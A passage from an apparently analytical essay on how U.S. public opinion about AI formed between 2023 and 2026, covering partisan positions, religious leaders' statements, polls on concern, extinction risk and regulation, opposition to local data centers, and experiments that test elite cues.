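In October 2025 Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of a popular right-wing podcast, signed the same public statement as Hinton and Bengio. The signers wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The White House, meanwhile, was pushing for faster AI development.

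In a February 2024 television interview, Trump described AI as perhaps the most dangerous thing out there. But on the first day of his second term, he revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required companies to give the government data from safety tests of powerful AI systems. The next day he hosted Altman and other executives to announce enormous investments in data centers. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity," not AI safety.

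Investors supplied much of the argument for this policy. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs AI companies, wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Trump made another investor, David Sacks, his chief adviser on AI. Industry leaders promised thousands of jobs, an advantage over China and breakthroughs in medicine, according to the Daily Herald's *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*.

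Prominent Republicans disagreed openly, most visibly in November 2025, when the White House was trying to block state AI laws. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida compared the attempt to pandemic mask mandates and warned about the power of huge technology companies. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah recalled what social media had done to children's mental health. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also objected. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was among those who thought AI's rapid growth could undermine the party's appeal to working people. In 2023, he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had already proposed licensing advanced AI.

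Most of these critics talked about jobs, children, electricity bills and corporate power. Bannon, unusually, also campaigned against superintelligence. A Republican who took cues from DeSantis or Cox would learn to distrust AI companies, but not necessarily to fear that AI could kill everyone.

Trump has far more reach than his critics, and his endorsement carries more weight with his voters, as the POLITICO experiment suggested. But the critics were well-known conservatives using conservative arguments, so Republican listeners had no obvious partisan reason to reject what they said.

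They may also have been following voters. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told reporters that constituents increasingly raised concerns about AI and expected her to act. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative strategist who runs a group that campaigns for limits on AI, said of Trump's base that "MAGA is not for this." Steinhauser has an interest in that being true, and politicians like to present their own views as their voters' wishes. But governors take a risk when they contradict a president of their own party, and it is easier to explain why several would do so if they thought their voters agreed.

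### Democrats and the left

Democratic leaders did not offer one clear alternative. Biden's 2023 order required the safety data but also directed federal agencies to adopt AI. In 2024 California's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

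By late 2025 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona was proposing a tax on AI companies' profits to fund retraining for workers who lose their jobs. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who works with the Democrats, released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. A few months later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centers. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, acknowledged that technology policy was not "uniform among their coalition or among ours."

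Sanders's position is typical of the left in other countries. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used language models to classify what politicians said about AI and work in about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly described AI as an opportunity. Radical-left parties saw it as a threat to workers and wanted restrictions. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally but leaned toward helping firms adopt the technology. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55% involved enabling or investing in AI, 22% regulating or restricting it, and 2% compensating people who lost out.

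Bannon and Hawley fit this pattern much less well. Radical-right parties elsewhere joined the mainstream right in favoring AI adoption, even though earlier research had linked support for such parties to the risk of losing one's job to automation. The American populist right's hostility to AI companies may therefore be specific to the United States, and it would be unwise to expect the same split in Europe.

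Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government were more likely to present AI as an opportunity, while opposition parties tended to emphasize threats and regulation, even after allowing for ideology. If that holds in the United States, some Democratic criticism of AI may fade when Democrats next hold the White House, and some Republicans may raise new concerns. For now, most legislators say little about AI. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% of the speeches concerned AI and work.

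### Religious leaders

Some of the most widely heard statements came from outside politics. In May 2025, two days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the Industrial Revolution with a letter on the rights of workers, and the new pope thought AI posed similar challenges to human dignity, justice and labor. The following month he expressed concern about AI's effects on children's intellectual development.

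American Protestants had spoken publicly about AI earlier. The Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, passed a resolution in 2023 urging that human dignity guide the use of AI. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter to Trump. They supported AI tools that could cure diseases but opposed building autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knew how to control.

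Religious leaders may be well placed to influence people who distrust both scientists and Democrats. They can connect AI to beliefs their listeners already hold, and clergy can repeat the message every week. But nobody seems to have measured how many churchgoers have heard these statements or whether hearing them changed anyone's mind.

### How clear the party cue was

By the summer of 2026, many Americans still did not associate AI with either party. In July, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported that 51% of the 3,554 adults in a Pew Research Center survey agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 73% agreed with one party or the other on economic policy.

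Two polls in September seemed to contradict each other. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for the Democrats, although its free summary gave no percentages for the parties.

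Differences in the samples may explain part of this. Rasmussen questioned only likely voters (1,074 of them), which would tend to favor Democrats, because in Pew's July survey 39% of Democrats but only 22% of Republicans had thought a lot about the coming election. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats 13 points ahead on AI among registered voters at the end of the month. Timing may also matter, since Rasmussen began its interviews the day after the Times/Siena results came out, in a week when Trump was attacking people who warn about AI.

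Question wording matters even more, though it mostly affects how many people choose a party at all. The YouGov survey *Party Handling of Issues* let people answer that the parties were about the same, and most didn't pick one.

| Poll | Who answered | Question about AI | Democrats | Republicans | Neither party chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times/Siena | Voters | Which party do you trust more to handle it? | 40% | 42% | about 18% |
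| Quinnipiac | Registered voters | Which party can do a better job? | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| YouGov | Adult citizens | Which party does a better job? | 18% | 20% | about 63% |

Quinnipiac's interviewers recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, but 16% still gave no opinion on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the other six issues. Many people who name a party on AI are probably guessing or choosing the party they generally prefer. General preference can't explain the Times/Siena result, though, because Democrats led on every other issue in that poll. Neither party appears to have had a secure advantage in the September polls.

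Trump's own position was much clearer than his party's, but many voters did not know it. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, asked whether he put innovation or safety first. Among Republicans, 42% answered innovation, 28% answered safety and 30% were not sure. 42% of Republicans were also unsure whether they approved of his handling of AI policy, although almost all had an opinion of his performance as president. A Republican who supports AI safety rules may therefore be defying Trump, or may believe that Trump supports them too.

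## How public concern about AI formed

Many Americans were uneasy about AI years before either party gave them a reason to be. This only partly supports the bottom-up account, because they could have picked up their unease from scientists, executives and journalists.

Polls on AI also measure several things that are easy to confuse: general unease, support for regulation, belief in extinction risk, and salience. A voter can feel uneasy about chatbots and want the government to regulate them, yet doubt that AI will ever kill anyone. These measures have changed at different times, so they probably have different causes. The best evidence comes from questions that pollsters have repeated word for word, but Our World in Data notes that these are rare.

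### Opinion before 2023

Zhang and Dafoe's June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), provides an early baseline. After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% of respondents supported developing it and 22% opposed it. When asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical human, 34% expected them to be bad for humanity and 26% expected them to be good. The 34% included 12% who chose "extremely bad," an answer that mentioned possible human extinction.

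In the same survey, 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management. Few people would disagree with such a general statement, so this is weak evidence of support for any particular law. But it shows that people were open to oversight more than four years before ChatGPT came out.

In January 2023, Monmouth University (2023) repeated several questions from its 2015 poll, including one that another firm had asked in 1987. The share of Americans who thought AI would do society more harm than good was 39% in 1987, 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023. The share who thought machines that could think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy was 72% in 2015 and 73% in 2023. These opinions barely changed between 2015 and 2023, even though the share who had heard a lot about AI nearly tripled, from 12% to 35%.

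The share of respondents who were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023. The expert statements of 2023 can't explain this increase, because they came later. Earlier warnings might, since Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had both spoken publicly about the danger in 2014. But people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. Zaller's model predicts that if these warnings had created the fear, people who followed AI news would have been the most worried, unless they also heard reassurances.

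### The jump in 2023

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

According to the field dates in Pew Research Center (2026), the jump in concern happened between mid-December 2022, when ChatGPT was two weeks old, and early August 2023. By then tens of millions of people had tried it, and the public had heard about the open letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. The Pew results alone can't show which of these mattered.

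AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, includes several questions that pollsters asked more than once in 2023. The think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) ran one such poll on June 2 and 3, days after the extinction statement. In it, 32% of adults said they worried at least a fair amount in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, compared with 29% in April. Support for a six-month pause on some AI development was 58% in a YouGov poll in April and 56% in June. The statement therefore seems to have had little immediate effect, although many people had probably not heard of it yet.

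The pause letter doesn't seem to have turned people against chatbots either. Between January and May 2023, the share of respondents who told YouGov that text-writing AI was good for society rose from 13% to 19%, while the share who called it bad barely changed.

In Pew's series, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between 2022 and 2023. Older people use chatbots much less than younger people, yet their concern grew at least as much, so bad experiences with the products can't be the main reason. News coverage is a more likely cause, since it reached all age groups. But the coverage mixed expert warnings with stories about cheating students, threatened jobs and AI's surprising abilities, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

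| Repeated question | Earlier result | Later result | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence (Monmouth University) | 44%, April 2015 | 55%, January 2023 | Scattered expert warnings, release of ChatGPT |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 | Spread of ChatGPT, pause letter, extinction statement |
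| Worry at least a fair amount in daily life (Rethink Priorities, in AI Impacts) | 29%, April 2023 | 32%, June 2023 | Extinction statement |
| Support a six-month pause (YouGov, in AI Impacts) | 58%, April 2023 | 56%, June 2023 | Extinction statement |

### A stable average with changes underneath

The national average has been flat since 2023, but some age groups have moved sharply in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 42% in 2023. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share fell from 59% to 47%.

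Democrats and Republicans also moved in opposite directions. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Republicans were the more concerned party from 2021 onward. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, but by June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%.

Republicans became less worried, and Democrats more worried, over a period when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican who promoted AI. Zaller found the same kind of reversal in worry about the budget deficit. Cues from Trump may have caused some of the Republican decline. Republicans may instead have felt safer with their own party in charge, without knowing anything about Trump's AI policy. In a separate Pew survey in March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate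 AI effectively. Either way, half of Republicans were still more concerned than excited five months into Trump's term.

Other pollsters found more change in overall unease. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Pew asks how people feel about AI and Gallup asks about its consequences, so people could have come to see AI as more useful in 2024 and 2025 while feeling no better about it.

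The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Of those surveyed, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and 17% expected a positive one. Medical research was the only one of seven areas in which more people expected benefits than harm. Asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 24% answered "about the same," the highest share for any of eight issues. Even so, 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. Many people evidently judge a leader's handling of AI by whether they like the leader.

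### Support for regulation

Most Americans supported regulating AI well before 2023. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll listed by AI Impacts, 71% wanted national regulations and 14% did not. The gap between the parties depends heavily on the question asked.

In Monmouth's January 2023 poll, 70% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans favored a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Neither party had yet taken a clear position on AI, so voters were probably applying their existing opinions of federal agencies. In April 2025 political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked whether the government should strictly regulate AI, without mentioning a new agency. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed. Party made no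 significant difference once they accounted for characteristics such as age, income and ideology. This is weaker evidence of agreement between the parties than it seems, because ideology and party overlap so much in the United States that accounting for ideology also removes much of the difference between parties.

By early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some of that gap may reflect Democrats' general dissatisfaction with the Trump administration. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% said the government had done too little. Support for regulation therefore doesn't come only from fear, and much of it would probably remain if reassuring messages from AI companies reduced that fear.

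### Extinction risk and salience

In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. By late 2024 this had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing news site. YouGov (2025) found that concern had risen again since March 2025. Concern about extinction therefore fell during the year and a half after the best-known expert warning, which is evidence against the warning having permanently changed public opinion.

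Small changes in wording affect poll results more than the passage of time does. In the summer of 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors caution, offered four answers, from "extremely concerned" to "not at all." About three-quarters of people were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to the human race. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's summary, reports figures of 75% for Democrats and 78% for Republicans. Three of the four answers expressed concern, which may have encouraged people to say they were worried.

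Numerical estimates are even less stable. In March 2023 the polling company Public First asked people to choose among six answers for the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In June Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 and got a median of 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. Most people probably had no estimate in mind and made one up on the spot, as Zaller's model predicts.

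There is one hint that experts influenced belief in extinction risk. In the late 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. In January 2023, before the expert statements, Monmouth had found no such difference between people who followed AI news and people who did not. If expert cues influenced opinion, attentive people should have become more worried than the rest. But the two polls asked different questions, and people who claim to know a great deal about AI may differ from others in many ways.

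American polls don't support the steep drop that some advocates cite, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The advocates attribute these figures to the Seismic Foundation. On the most similar question that was repeated, YouGov's about extinction, concern fell by 10 points over a similar period. The 67% also matches a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, in which that share of Americans said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately could not control. If the 67% came from that poll, the two figures come from different questions, and the gap between them is weak evidence that anyone became less worried.

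Salience has been much lower than any of these figures for concern. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 68% of adults worried about AI only a little, if at all, in their daily lives. In the April 2023 YouGov poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did. In Public First's March 2023 poll, AI ranked sixth of seven dangers that people might worry about over the next 50 years. People can agree with a pollster that AI might end humanity without giving it much thought or committing to do anything about it.

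### Explanations that need no party cue

Fear for jobs is the oldest and most common worry about AI. It was already widespread in 2015 and has grown since. Pew Research Center found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The share rose from 61% to 73% among adults under 30, the group whose general concern has grown most since 2023. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a bigger increase, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

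Experts could have caused part of this increase. Dario Amodei warned about entry-level office jobs in May 2025, between the two Quinnipiac polls, and the news covered his warning widely. Young people were also looking for those jobs, so their experience and the expert warnings supported the same conclusion. But nearly three-quarters of Americans already held this belief in 2015, so Amodei can't have created it.

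Personal job worries also vary by party. In the early 2026 Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Differences in age and occupation may explain some of this gap, but even people's answers about their own jobs don't measure experience alone.

People's use of AI products explains differences in opinion between them better than it explains changes in opinion over time. In June and July 2026, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for party, age, education and several other characteristics. Once they accounted for use, how much people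 had heard about AI did not predict their outlook, which counts against the simple explanation that news makes people pessimistic.

People who already dislike AI tend to avoid it, so we can't conclude that using AI makes people like it. If use reliably reduced concern, concern should have fallen as chatbots spread. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of adults now use chatbots, up substantially since the summer of 2024. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports a rise from 33% to 49%. Yet 40% of adults in the same survey expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one.

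Distrust of technology companies is another plausible source of concern. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans trusted university researchers and the military most to develop AI, and Facebook least. News coverage had contributed to Facebook's low rating. Three months earlier, journalists had revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users. In a June 2023 Ipsos poll, 83% did not trust companies to develop AI responsibly, and 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate it. Distrust of companies may explain why people want rules, but many of the same people doubt that the government can write good ones.

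Fiction is the hardest explanation to test because almost all Americans grew up with stories about murderous machines, so researchers can't compare them with similar Americans who didn't. Films about such machines were popular long before the 2015 poll, and they may be why so many people can easily imagine AI turning against humanity. Fiction can't explain the timing of the 2023 jump, since the stories had been around for decades, but it may have made people more willing to accept the experts' warnings about a danger they had already seen on screen.

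Broad values may work in a similar way. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021 about six uses of AI, from medical diagnosis to weapons. Individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and general skepticism about technology all helped predict people's attitudes to AI. People who expected AI to be beneficial were more supportive of using it, but not of governing it. That fits the Annenberg finding that many optimists also want more regulation.

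The survey took place well before ChatGPT and the 2023 statements, so those can't have produced the pattern. But the researchers' statistical model assumes that values cause opinions about AI, so it can't test whether they do. The researchers argue, reasonably, that people discussed AI too little in 2021 for it to have changed their basic values. The more important gap is that people can't learn what an AI system can do from their values alone. A person who distrusts new technology still has to hear from someone that AI might take jobs or escape control, and their values then affect whether they believe it.

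Beliefs about who will win and lose from AI also form recognizable sets. Sophie Borwein and colleagues, whose study Dolan describes, surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians on how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs. They used latent class analysis, which groups people who give similar answers to many questions, and found four groups. The most optimistic people thought AI would help workers and make products cheaper and better, and they favored retraining and education for anyone it displaced. The people who felt most threatened thought companies would use AI to replace workers and save money, and they favored slowing or banning some uses.

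These groups matched existing political preferences, and Borwein and colleagues think politicians could easily exploit the divisions. Some people surely formed such organized beliefs by thinking about AI for themselves, but people who had learned one of Converse's "packages" from elites would also hold beliefs that go together, and a single survey can't distinguish the two.

### Why a partisan gap does not prove cue-taking

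For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 how important accuracy, safety, reducing bias and promoting positive social values were when choosing an AI service. Supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany rated all four as more important than other people did. The researchers call this pattern "consistent with party cues" and suggest that signals from elites help structure opinion.

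Party cues could explain this pattern, but it could equally have arisen without them. The study measured which party people supported but did not vary what they heard from any party. It also surveyed each person only once, so it can't show whether they adopted these views after their party did. People who care about fairness may have joined the Democrats or the Greens for that reason and then applied the same value to AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch controlled for political ideology, but they used a single seven-point left-right scale, which misses many differences in values.

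Democrats and Greens also placed more importance on accuracy, which the parties do not argue about. This makes the cue explanation less likely, because a general tendency to expect more from AI services would explain the difference more easily than a message from party leaders would.

### Data centers

Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, give people something local to oppose. The order of events is also clearer for data centers than for AI in general.

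Residents and local officials seem to have objected first. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure. Between April and June, local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of data center projects, more than in all earlier quarters since 2023 combined, according to a monitoring group cited in *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025).

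They also describe a dispute in Lordstown, Ohio, near one of the Stargate sites. A developer wanted to build a separate $3.6 billion data center there and offered $10.8 million for improvements to the water system. The village council tried to block large data centers because of power costs, water use and pollution. A 78-year-old retiree told the council that he couldn't afford a bigger electricity or water bill. The mayor said that four council elections in November 2025 had depended on whether candidates opposed such projects. The region had lost 40% of its manufacturing jobs in two decades, but the center would have employed only 120 people permanently.

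State and national politicians mostly followed. Democratic candidates for governor in Virginia and New Jersey promised in 2025 to protect households from higher electricity prices, and in 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to data center construction. In a December 2025 survey of 4,655 Americans published by the advocacy group Climate Power (2026), only 11% had heard a lot about new data centers in the country, with little difference between Harris and Trump voters. Yet a majority already opposed building them near people's homes. People who have barely heard of an issue can't be repeating a party position on it, although many may simply have been objecting to any large industrial building near their home.

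Opposition then grew quickly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results of two surveys about four months apart.

| Group or question | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centers in their area: all adults | 49% | 61% |
| Democrats | 57% | 69% |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% |
| Under 30 | 58% | 70% |
| 65 and older | 41% | 57% |
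| Heavy AI users | 48% | 60% |
| Expect AI to harm the country: all adults | 42% | 39% |
| Say government has done too little to regulate AI: all adults | 65% | 68% |

Among the 1,241 people who took part in both waves of this panel survey, opposition rose by 12.5 points, so the increase reflects people changing their minds rather than a different sample. Republicans moved at least as much as Democrats even though Trump was promoting data centers, which is hard to explain if Republicans were following him. But they may have been following other Republicans, since some state leaders had begun to criticize the industry.

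Polls by other organizations find different levels of opposition, mostly because they ask differently. Gallup found 71% opposed in early March 2026, while Annenberg found 49% at about the same time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) for the Gallup figure. But 30% of Annenberg's respondents chose a neutral answer, while almost everyone in Gallup's poll took a side. Changes within one poll series are more informative than differences between polls. For example, TechRadar (2026) reports that the share of registered voters who would strongly support a data center near them fell from 13% to 4% in the year to August 2026.

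### The gap between the parties

In a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters, 61% opposed building data centers to power AI, including 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the AI backlash is a Democratic hoax*).

A 28-point gap shows that party matters, but not how. Democrats may be following Sanders or opposing something they associate with Trump. They may also care more about the environment. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm environmental protection, a 21-point gap. Party leaders helped create the partisan divide over the environment in earlier decades, so their old cues may be influencing opinion on data centers even if voters have heard no new ones.

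It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Annenberg found a gap of 18 points in its first survey and 15 in its second, but it asked about data centers in people's own area, where self-interest probably brings the parties closer together. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) summarizes polls in which support had fallen most among Democrats since January, which would widen the gap.

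The Republican figure is more revealing than the gap because almost half of likely Republican voters opposed data centers even though their own president was energetically promoting them. He may have limited Republican opposition, but he had not persuaded these voters.

### Is it about AI at all?

Most of the evidence suggests that people oppose data centers mainly because of their local effects. The Verge Today (2026) reports that half of the opponents in Gallup's research mentioned the effect on resources. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. Only 12% would support a data center that raised monthly energy bills by $50. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition rose by 12 points while expectations about AI hardly changed,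 and heavy users of AI were about as opposed as people who never used it.

Public First and the technology think tank ITIF surveyed 2,007 adults in August 2026 and found that many would rather leave land undeveloped than have a data center on it. Seb Wride of Public First argues in ITIF (2026) that this opposition reflects "growing concern about AI in general" and not only concern about water and energy. Other large buildings also use land and power, so the intensity of the opposition does suggest that something about AI or the companies behind it contributes. But Annenberg did not find concern about AI growing, as it should have if that were the main cause.

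Neither explanation has much to do with extinction. Someone who votes against a data center because of electricity bills might accept one whose owner paid for its power plant, but that would not make AI safer. Opponents may still ally with people who want to regulate AI companies, but their opposition is not evidence that they fear catastrophe.

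## Experiments that vary the speaker or the message on AI

Researchers have run several randomized experiments on opinion about AI, but nearly all vary the message rather than the speaker.

To test an elite cue, researchers have to give two groups the same proposal and change only the name of its supporter. If one group instead reads that AI will destroy jobs and the other reads that it will create them, the first group may end up wanting more regulation, but that would show the effect of the argument and wouldn't measure the influence of elites. Afrouzi and colleagues came close to changing only the speaker in their work on immigration, where they compared presidents' speeches with an actor's recordings of the same words.

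### The missing test of a party cue

A search of research available by early December 2026 found no experiment that randomly told people which party or named politician supported an AI policy and then asked what they thought of the policy. This is surprising because such an experiment would be cheap. For example, researchers could ask about compulsory safety tests for powerful AI models, telling some participants that Trump supports them, others that he opposes them, and the rest nothing about his position. Trump has called AI dangerous and has also promoted its rapid development, so researchers might find real statements on both sides, as Barber and Pope did on other issues.

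Several studies only come close to this design. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asked about data center policies in *CAP Utilites and Data Centers Polling* (2026), but each policy carried a fixed party label. A proposal from "some Republicans" that AI companies voluntarily build power stations for their data centers drew support from 93% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters. A proposal from "some Democrats" that AI companies be required to pay the full costs of their power drew support from 97% of Harris voters and 42% of Trump voters.

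The poll can't show whether these gaps come from strong party cues or from the policies themselves, because nobody read the Republican policy with a Democratic label, or the reverse. The Republican policy was voluntary and the Democratic one compulsory, and Trump voters may prefer voluntary arrangements whoever proposes them. Content does seem to matter when the label stays the same. Only 22% of Trump voters supported another proposal from "some Democrats," a compulsory pause on building AI data centers, 20 points fewer than supported making companies pay for their power.

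Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly paired candidates' parties with positions on AI, but they measured votes rather than opinions of the policy. Their survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, covered almost 6,200 Americans. Each participant considered a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Participants then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

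Trump voters and Harris voters both preferred candidates who would make the companies liable. Opinions differed more on preemption, meaning a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who supported preemption lost favor with voters on both sides. In the states where he did worst, Republican-leaning voters favored such candidates. Toscano and Stone conclude that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners," but their result for those states contradicts this. The experiment measures how a position on AI changes people's view of a politician, whereas elite cue theory is about how politicians change people's views on an issue.

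The last of three studies in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) also comes close to testing elite cues. Its 4,451 participants, all American partisans, read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. They then said whether regulation should take priority over innovation and whether they would support a moratorium on AI. Anyone who wanted stricter rules after reading about the other party's deceptions would have been reacting to misconduct, not following a leader's position.

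Party loyalty can also affect how people respond to AI itself. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. The AI was the speaker here, so the experiment measured trust in a chatbot, not support for an AI policy. But it suggests politicians who call a chatbot partisan can make their supporters less willing to learn from it.

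Newer work may not fill the gap either. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial that began in August 2026, randomly varies which identity people think about, such as their economic identity, when they judge AI's consequences, but it does not vary what party leaders say.

### Scientists, journalists and anonymous quotations

Mitts and Raviv randomly varied the content and source of media messages about AI, then measured support for regulating AI. This design could separate the effect of a cue from that of an argument, but they do not name the sources or report results in their abstract. The best available result therefore comes from an experiment on a narrower subject, AI's effect on the environment.

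In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. One group read nothing. The other four read a short text that was either positive (AI saves energy in buildings and helps monitor the environment) or negative (AI uses a lot of electricity and adds to carbon emissions). Each text came from either a scientist or a news outlet.

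Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. People who had read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The positive text raised ratings by 20.7 points when it came from the news and 20.4 when it came from a scientist. The negative text lowered them by 30.4 and 28.4 points, respectively. Ratings therefore differed by about 50 points between the positive and negative texts, but by at most 2 points between the two sources of the same text.

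Brodeur and colleagues measured more than a dozen outcomes and found a difference between the messengers on only one, how much people preferred an AI-enabled fridge to a traditional one. With that many outcomes, one such difference could easily be due to chance.

Sources may still matter on AI. The news versions reported scientists' findings, so participants in every group got their information from scientists, directly or at second hand. Neither source belonged to a party. No group read the text without a source, so the experiment can't show how much a scientist's authority adds to an argument. The comparison was also less precise for policy than for beliefs. A negative text from a scientist raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 7.6 points, compared with an average of 5.4 points across both negative texts. The news version must have had a smaller effect,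 but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

The Institute for Family Studies survey also measured agreement with statements by public figures, without telling participants who had made them. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, the institute's summary, reports that voters agree more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with those by the investor Marc Andreessen. Because the summary names the speakers, the comparison is easy to mistake for a test of their influence, but Toscano and Stone deliberately removed the names so that participants would react only to the words.

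| Source of the quotation (hidden from participants) | Main point | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI should exercise moral judgment | 60% | not given in the text |
| Josh Hawley | AI harms working people and empowers a rich elite | 44% | not given in the text |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | The US should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% | 21% |
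| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a duty | 32% | 31% |

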